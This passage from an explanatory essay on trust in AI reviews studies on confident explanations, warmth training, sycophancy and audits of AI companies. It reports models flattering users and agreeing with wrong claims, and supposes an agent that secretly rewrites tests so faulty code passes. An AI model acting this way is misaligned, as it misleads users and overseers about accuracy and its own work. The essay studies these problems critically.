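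If we pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, participants who read the models' ordinary explanations thought the right one more likely to be correct only 59% or 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. The models' calculations therefore held useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but participants could not get it from the explanations.

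In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. They also had the models write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure of an answer, regardless of the probability the models had assigned to it. Participants were more confident in answers with long explanations than with short ones, and least confident in answers with no explanation. But long explanations did not help them pick out the right answers. They succeeded 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, and the researchers found moderate evidence that there was no real difference.

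A longer explanation can help people who know enough to check it. A physicist could check each step of a long answer about colliding carts and find the mistake. Most of these participants lacked that kind of knowledge, so a long explanation affected them much as the calm voice affected George.

Participants were much less confident when a model wrote that it was not sure. The researchers then looked only at cases where the wording roughly matched the probability the model had assigned. In those cases, participants' estimates were more accurate, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. "I am not sure" can therefore be a useful cue, as long as a system produces it when its answer is more likely to be wrong.

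### Warmth and flattery

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether making a chatbot friendlier changes more than its manner. They took real conversations between people and chatbots, rewrote the chatbots' replies in a warmer style while trying to preserve the content, and trained five models on the rewritten conversations. Then they asked the original and warm versions questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

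The original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task. The warm versions' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, 11.9 points higher when the user mentioned feeling sad, and 11 points higher when the user suggested a wrong answer. The Oxford Internet Institute's research summary, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models reject it, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response" and treat the idea as plausible.

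Ibrahim and colleagues also trained some of the models on the same conversations in a cold style. These versions did about as well as the originals or better, so the extra training alone probably did not make the warm models less reliable. With one exception, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a company that chose a chatbot by those scores would usually have missed the problem.

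The experiment measured the models' mistakes, not how much people trusted them. But people who compared the replies found the warm versions warmer, and Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth by how far a reply leads users to infer good intentions. Training therefore gave the models more of the appearance of trustworthiness while making them less accurate. Friendly chatbots are not necessarily less accurate, since a company could train for warmth and accuracy together.

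The best recent evidence on the effect on trust itself concerns sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users or flatter them too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common sycophancy is by giving 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged the writer to be at fault in every case, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

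They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds of chat. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. Compared with people who talked to the critical version, those who talked to the flattering version came away more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. But they rated the model's competence 8% higher and its morality 9% higher, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again.

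Many people who talked to the flattering version called it fair, objective or honest. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 draft of the paper, they mentioned its objectivity about as often as people who talked to the critical version mentioned that version's objectivity. This is worrying because people often ask an outsider about a quarrel to find out whether they are being unfair.

However, the critical version's advice was also flawed. The researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous quarrels, and this version found fault with everyone, including any participants who had behaved well. Those participants had good reason to trust it less, so part of the difference in trust may reflect reasonable annoyance with it.

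The other two experiments avoid this problem. Participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum, in which other users had already judged them to be in the wrong, so the flattering reply was more likely to be mistaken. One of these experiments, with 804 participants, also varied how human the reply sounded, and flattery still raised ratings of the AI's competence and morality by about 6% each. The effects are modest and the quarrels were imagined, but telling people they were right when they were probably wrong made them trust the system more.

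### Trusting good systems too little

People can also distrust a system for poor reasons. In the remaining experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some of the 801 participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. The replies were identical and all written by AI. On a scale from 0 to 7, people who thought the reply came from an AI rated its source about half a point lower for competence and a full point lower for morality.

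Some of this caution may be reasonable, since the same researchers found that AI systems take users' side more often than people do. But flattery changed participants' views of the quarrel about as much whether they thought it came from a person or an AI. Everett and colleagues describe a similar result from a study in several countries, where people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but changed their minds about as much after hearing from either. Surveys may therefore overstate how wary people are of AI in practice.

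Another common reason people trust a system too little is that they saw it make a single mistake. Schlicker and colleagues note that people seem to underestimate systems after seeing them fail, which researchers call algorithm aversion. A system that is right 95% of the time has a 64% chance of making at least one mistake in 20 uses, so someone who gave up on it at the first mistake would probably soon stop using a good system. This is the same error as trusting a chatbot after five correct answers, because both users draw a large conclusion from a small sample.

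People may also reject good advice because they overrate themselves. In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) cite a study in which operators did not use automation when they trusted it less than their own abilities. Raees and Papangelis also list people's belief that they can decide without help as one reason they refuse advice.

Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study trusted the models too much in some ways and too little in others. They generally overestimated how often the models' multiple-choice answers were right. But when they replaced a model's answer with their own, they were right only 33% of the time, and would have been right 39% of the time if they had kept it. Making them more suspicious of every answer would not have helped much. Visser and colleagues argue more generally that lowering trust makes people reject good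 advice as well as bad, so people need ways to recognise which answers to doubt.

### Training for approval

Companies often train chatbots partly on people's ratings. In one common method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. Engineers train a second program to predict these choices, then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that this program scores highly. This makes the chatbot more truthful if the raters can tell which answer is true. Otherwise, they have to go by cues such as length, confidence and agreement, and the training rewards the chatbot for producing those cues.

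Steyvers and colleagues' participants would probably have favoured longer explanations, and Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the quality of flattering replies 9% to 15% higher. Cheng and colleagues think that training models to satisfy users has probably already made them more flattering. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting a flattering chatbot. An earlier version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which training on human preferences made models more helpful but less accurate.

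A small model shows how far appearance and trustworthiness can separate. Suppose a system's apparent score is its trustworthiness plus its presentation. Both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0, and neither depends on the other. Trustworthiness has a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 1, and presentation has one of 2. To find out how much of a score comes from trustworthiness, we square these spreads, which gives 1 and 4. Trustworthiness accounts for 1 part in 5 of the variation, so a system with a score of 4 has an expected trustworthiness of

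4 × 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.8.

The other 3.2 points come from presentation. A user who took the score at face value would think she had found a system more trustworthy than all but about one in 30,000. On average, it is more trustworthy than roughly four in five, and there is a 19% chance that it is less trustworthy than the average system. There is only a 56% chance that it is more trustworthy than a system that scores 3.

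Suppose a company makes 100 versions of a system and releases the one with the highest apparent score. That version will score about 5.6 on average, of which about 1.1 is trustworthiness and 4.5 is presentation. Choosing by trustworthiness alone would have raised the trustworthiness part to about 2.5. The released version is still more trustworthy, on average, than one chosen at random. But it looks about 4.5 points better than it is, while a random version would, on average, look as good as it is. Training for approval can therefore improve a system and also make people overrate it.

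The result depends on presentation and trustworthiness being independent, but Jacovi and colleagues point out that well-funded companies tend to be good at both. If the correlation were 0.5, a system with a score of 4 would have an expected trustworthiness of about 1.1. However, Ibrahim and colleagues found that training for warmth made models less accurate, which would lower the correlation. At minus 0.5, users could learn nothing about trustworthiness from the score, and if the correlation were more negative than that, systems with higher scores would tend to be less trustworthy.

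In principle, a user who knew these figures could correct for them by dividing every score by five. But she doesn't know how much work a company has put into presentation, and she learned to judge warmth and confidence by dealing with people.

A system can also win approval by cheating. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a program so that it passes all its tests, and the agent secretly rewrites the tests so that the faulty program passes. She sees a finished job, and would probably have given a lower rating to an honest agent that told her it could not find the fault. A published record of how often the agent cheats would be a more relevant cue than the finished job, but it could help her only if she knew about it and used it.

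## Should developers and governments aim for more trust?

A published record of how often AI agents cheat would probably make people trust some of them less. The philosopher Onora O'Neill would not count that loss of trust as a failure if the record were accurate. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she says that "more trust is not an intelligent aim" and that she would like more trust in the trustworthy but not in the untrustworthy.

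She gives her reasons in a 2009 lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?* People benefit from their own trust only if they place it well, though a swindler can also benefit from it, as Bernard Madoff did when investors handed him billions. Opinion polls measure trust but don't show whether people have placed it well. In a 2007 British poll, 90% of people said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists, but a patient can't use either figure to determine whether her own doctor is honest.

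Suppose that in each of two countries, half of AI users have a good system and half have a bad one. In the first country, 70% of each group trust their system. In the second, 85% of people with a good system trust it and 15% of people with a bad one do, so 50% of users trust their system overall. A poll would show more trust in the first country, but in the second, more people benefit from good systems and far fewer follow bad ones.

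O'Neill thinks that to place their trust well, people need trustworthy institutions and evidence of that trustworthiness that non-experts can use. Institutions often fail to provide such evidence. Hospitals give patients consent forms that few can understand. School league tables are easy to read, but they count a pass in every subject equally. An AI company could make either mistake by publishing hundreds of pages of test results or a single score out of 100.

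O'Neill's argument from polls is weaker. She notes that Britain spent twenty or thirty years making professionals more accountable while polls reported falling trust, and infers that the accountability measures were flawed. But by her own standard, a fall in trust is bad only if the professionals deserved that trust. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), she had also questioned whether trust had fallen, since people who told pollsters they distrusted hospital consultants still wanted their operations.

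### Trust as a way to get AI used

Governments often want trust because it encourages people to use AI. The European Commission's expert group on AI (AI HLEG) wrote in the December 2018 draft of its guidelines that an ethical approach would "generate user trust and facilitate broader uptake of AI". The group was more careful in the final version of April 2019, warning that if AI systems and the people behind them are not "demonstrably worthy of trust", people may adopt the technology more slowly and miss large social and economic benefits.

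There is good reason to worry about this, because too much distrust can lead to deaths. O'Neill's own example is the MMR vaccine. Parents who wrongly thought it more dangerous than measles put their own and other people's children at risk. Miriam's hospital could make a similar mistake. In the trial we imagined there, the radiologists missed five more tumours in every hundred than the AI system did. If the hospital sees 1,000 patients with tumours a year, radiologists who ignored the system would miss tumours in about 50 more patients than the system would.

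These benefits are a reason for a government to test good systems and publicise the results, but they are the wrong kind of reason for a patient to trust a system.

Defenders of the guidelines can reply that the expert group wanted to earn trust by making AI trustworthy, which is what O'Neill recommends. They are mostly right. Aiming for more trust conflicts with aiming for trustworthiness only when people already trust a system more than they should, or when good evidence would make them trust it less. A government that cares only about uptake has no reason to correct the excess trust or provide the evidence.

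The second conflict is a real possibility. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (Duenser and Douglas, 2023) reviewed 172 papers that discuss trust in connection with principles of AI ethics. Of these, 108 linked trust to transparency or explainability, and many assumed that this would build trust. The evidence was unclear, and in some cases transparency may reduce trust. Transparency is working as intended if people trust a bad system less after learning how it works.

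### Ethics washing

Some critics call talk of trustworthy AI "ethics washing" because they think it mainly helps companies look responsible while avoiding binding rules. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, made this charge in a German newspaper in April 2019. He wrote that only four of the group's 52 members were ethicists and that industry had too much influence. He had helped draft a list of "red lines", or uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons and government scoring of citizens. The published guidelines described such uses as "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger called trustworthy AI a marketing story and said that only people can be trustworthy.

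Others objected to the idea as well as the process. The research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch and several Swiss academics responded to the draft with a comment called *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*. More recently, *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and concluded that those with the power to define trustworthiness shape what it means.

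Metzinger still thought the guidelines were the best available anywhere. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti argued in 2020 that companies' misuse of ethical language is a poor reason to dismiss moral philosophy, which can help people see through that misuse. The European Union later adopted binding rules in its AI Act, which became law in 2024 and bans some systems that score people on their social behaviour, one of the uses on Metzinger's list. The Act counts against the idea that the guidelines simply replaced regulation, although it might have come without them and does not cover military weapons.

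The charge is strongest against promises that nobody checks. Any company can publish a list of principles, whether or not it means them, so the list alone only makes the company look trustworthy. The list becomes a sign of trustworthiness only if breaking the promises would harm the company, which can happen only if someone finds out.

### Who answers for the system?

If Metzinger is right that only people can be trustworthy, trust in AI may really be trust in the people who make it. Durán and Pozzi attribute this view to the philosopher Margit Sutrop. It fits how people think about engineering. Nickel writes in *Trust in engineering* that a driver relies directly on a bridge and indirectly trusts the engineers who "stand behind" it. When the Quebec Bridge collapsed during construction in 1907 and killed dozens of workers, people lost confidence in engineers generally and blamed the consulting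 engineer, Theodore Cooper, who had stretched an established design too far without enough testing.

Sutrop is right to hold the makers of AI systems responsible for failures, but trusting the makers is not enough to justify trusting a system. AI systems learn from data, so they can behave in ways that honest and competent developers did not expect. In practice, people also separate trust in a company from trust in its products, and Duenser and Douglas point out that someone who distrusts the company can still have good reason to rely on a product.

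Philip Nickel's view, as Durán and Pozzi summarise it, is that trusting an AI system means giving it discretion over some question. We can then expect the system to meet certain standards, but its designers are responsible for whether it does. Suppose Bob, the lung specialist, lets a system decide which X-rays he should read first. If it puts an urgent case at the bottom of the pile, he can say it should have done better and complain to the people who built it.

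This improves on Sutrop's view, because it matters what Bob has handed over to the system as well as who made the system. It is less clear who should be responsible when one company trains a model, another adapts it for medicine and a hospital decides how to use it. Nickel notes that responsibility for technology has already spread from engineers to companies, governments and auditors.

Purves, Sturm and Madock, in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence* (2024), describe a dilemma for accounts of trustworthy AI. Either only full agents can be trustworthy, so calling AI trustworthy makes no sense, or trustworthiness is just reliability, so a good hammer is trustworthy too. They try to avoid both conclusions by modelling AI on institutions. They count the organisation around the software as part of the system and consider only systems that help decide whether someone qualifies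 for good or bad treatment.

On their account, a trustworthy system is competent, responds to the morally relevant facts in its setting, and publicly provides evidence of both. A benefits office's system, for example, should respond to how ill an applicant is and ignore her accent. The second condition excludes hammers but doesn't require the system to have feelings. The third condition, however, seems to confuse trustworthiness with the evidence for it. A skilled and fair village doctor is still trustworthy if she publishes no evidence of her skill or fairness. The condition is more plausible for a benefits office, which has power over people who cannot go elsewhere and arguably owes them an explanation.

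Their account does not cover personal assistants, which mostly carry out tasks for their users. Arianna Manzini and colleagues at Google argued in 2024 that trust in such assistants depends on competence and alignment. An assistant that books holidays needs to be good at finding cheap flights, and it should look for the flight that suits the user rather than one that pays the company a commission. Daniel's savings assistant is competent but fails on alignment. Manzini and colleagues apply both standards to developers too, and think that users need evidence from outside bodies, such as an audit, as well as from the company.

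### What an audit can tell the public

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the third American state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that, of the three, only Illinois requires annual independent audits. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

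The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they agreed to have internal safety controls, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to oversee all of this. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. On 3 December the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic would each hire an auditor by 31 December. Three days later, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that the auditors had no deadline for finishing their work.

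At the signing, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. An audit should give more confidence the more likely a bad company is to fail it. O'Neill jokes that managers think a good auditor comes promptly, signs anything and goes away. Suppose 80% of companies follow their own safety rules, and every auditor except the one in the joke passes 95% of those companies.

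| Auditor | Share of rule-breaking companies that pass | Chance that a company that passes follows its rules |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5% | About 99% |
| Lenient | 50% | About 88% |
| Signs anything | 100% | 80% |

The public learns nothing from the last auditor's approval, because an approved company is still 80% likely to follow its rules, the same as any other company. A company that can choose its auditor has some reason to avoid a strict one. The public therefore needs to know how often an auditor gives companies a failing result, and whether the auditor saw enough to find a problem.

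OpenAI has already made a start by signing agreements with four outside assessors in November, which it presented as meeting its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the assessors good choices but says the agreements fall short of the promise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. Access matters because an auditor who sees only what the company selects could easily miss what it wants to hide.

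What the audit covers also matters. According to BillTrack50's summary, the Illinois bill requires developers to publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks and sets requirements for publishing audit results. Skadden describes the audits as checks on developers' compliance. A clean result would be useful evidence about a company's precautions against disaster, but Tessa could learn very little from it about whether a chatbot is right about her heart medicine.

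Audits can make matters worse. O'Neill describes how targets gave schools a reason to choose easier exams and hospitals a reason to favour quick procedures. An AI company might likewise train its models to do well on whatever its auditor measures. Auditors could respond by changing their tests, but Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

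People also have to decide whether to trust the auditors. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways to do good and includes many people who worry about AI. Those ties are relevant to an evaluator's independence, but they are weak evidence about whether its tests are sound. O'Neill thinks there is no complete answer to the question of who will guard the guardians. For example, the General Medical Council was supposed to protect Alemi's patients, but it registered her despite a misspelt letter.

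### Does auditing leave room for trust?

Baier held that more auditing is a sign of less trust. This fits both her definition of trust as accepted vulnerability and accounts in which trusting someone means monitoring them less. If Illinois legislators had fully trusted AI companies, they probably would not have ordered annual audits.

But the person who orders the audit usually doesn't use the system. A patient who reads that independent testers found a diagnostic system accurate may stop asking for a second opinion. The audit is a sign that the regulator does not fully trust the company, but it also gives the patient a reason to trust the system more.

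Whether the patient comes to trust the company or only to rely on it depends on how the audit works. O'Neill says accountability can give institutions a reason to behave well and give other people evidence of how they behave. If a company is careful only because an auditor might catch it, its users are only relying on it, like Baier's shoppers after the poisoning, who relied on other people's fear of the guards. If the auditor finds that the company delayed a profitable product over a fault no outsider would have noticed, that is evidence that it deserves trust.

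Compulsory audits can make this second kind of evidence harder to find. Duenser and Douglas note that when people work under a system of control, others may attribute their good behaviour to the control. A company that invited auditors in before any law required it showed that it was willing to be audited. Once the law requires every large developer to hire an auditor, hiring one shows only that the company obeys the law, although the auditor's findings can still distinguish good companies from bad ones.

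Reliance is enough for many purposes. A passenger in a lift with a valid inspection certificate does not need to think about the manufacturer's character, provided the inspector did the job properly. Anyone who thinks trust requires good will would say that she only relies on the lift, and would say the same of an audited AI system. Jacovi and colleagues would say that she can trust either the lift or the AI system, and that her trust is warranted if a worse machine would have failed the inspection.

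However, a lift stays much the same between inspections, whereas an AI company may release several new models between annual audits. O'Neill says that people do not need trust where they have guarantees, but that every guarantee is incomplete. Someone who uses a model released a month after the audit has to depend on the company to have taken the same care without an auditor there.
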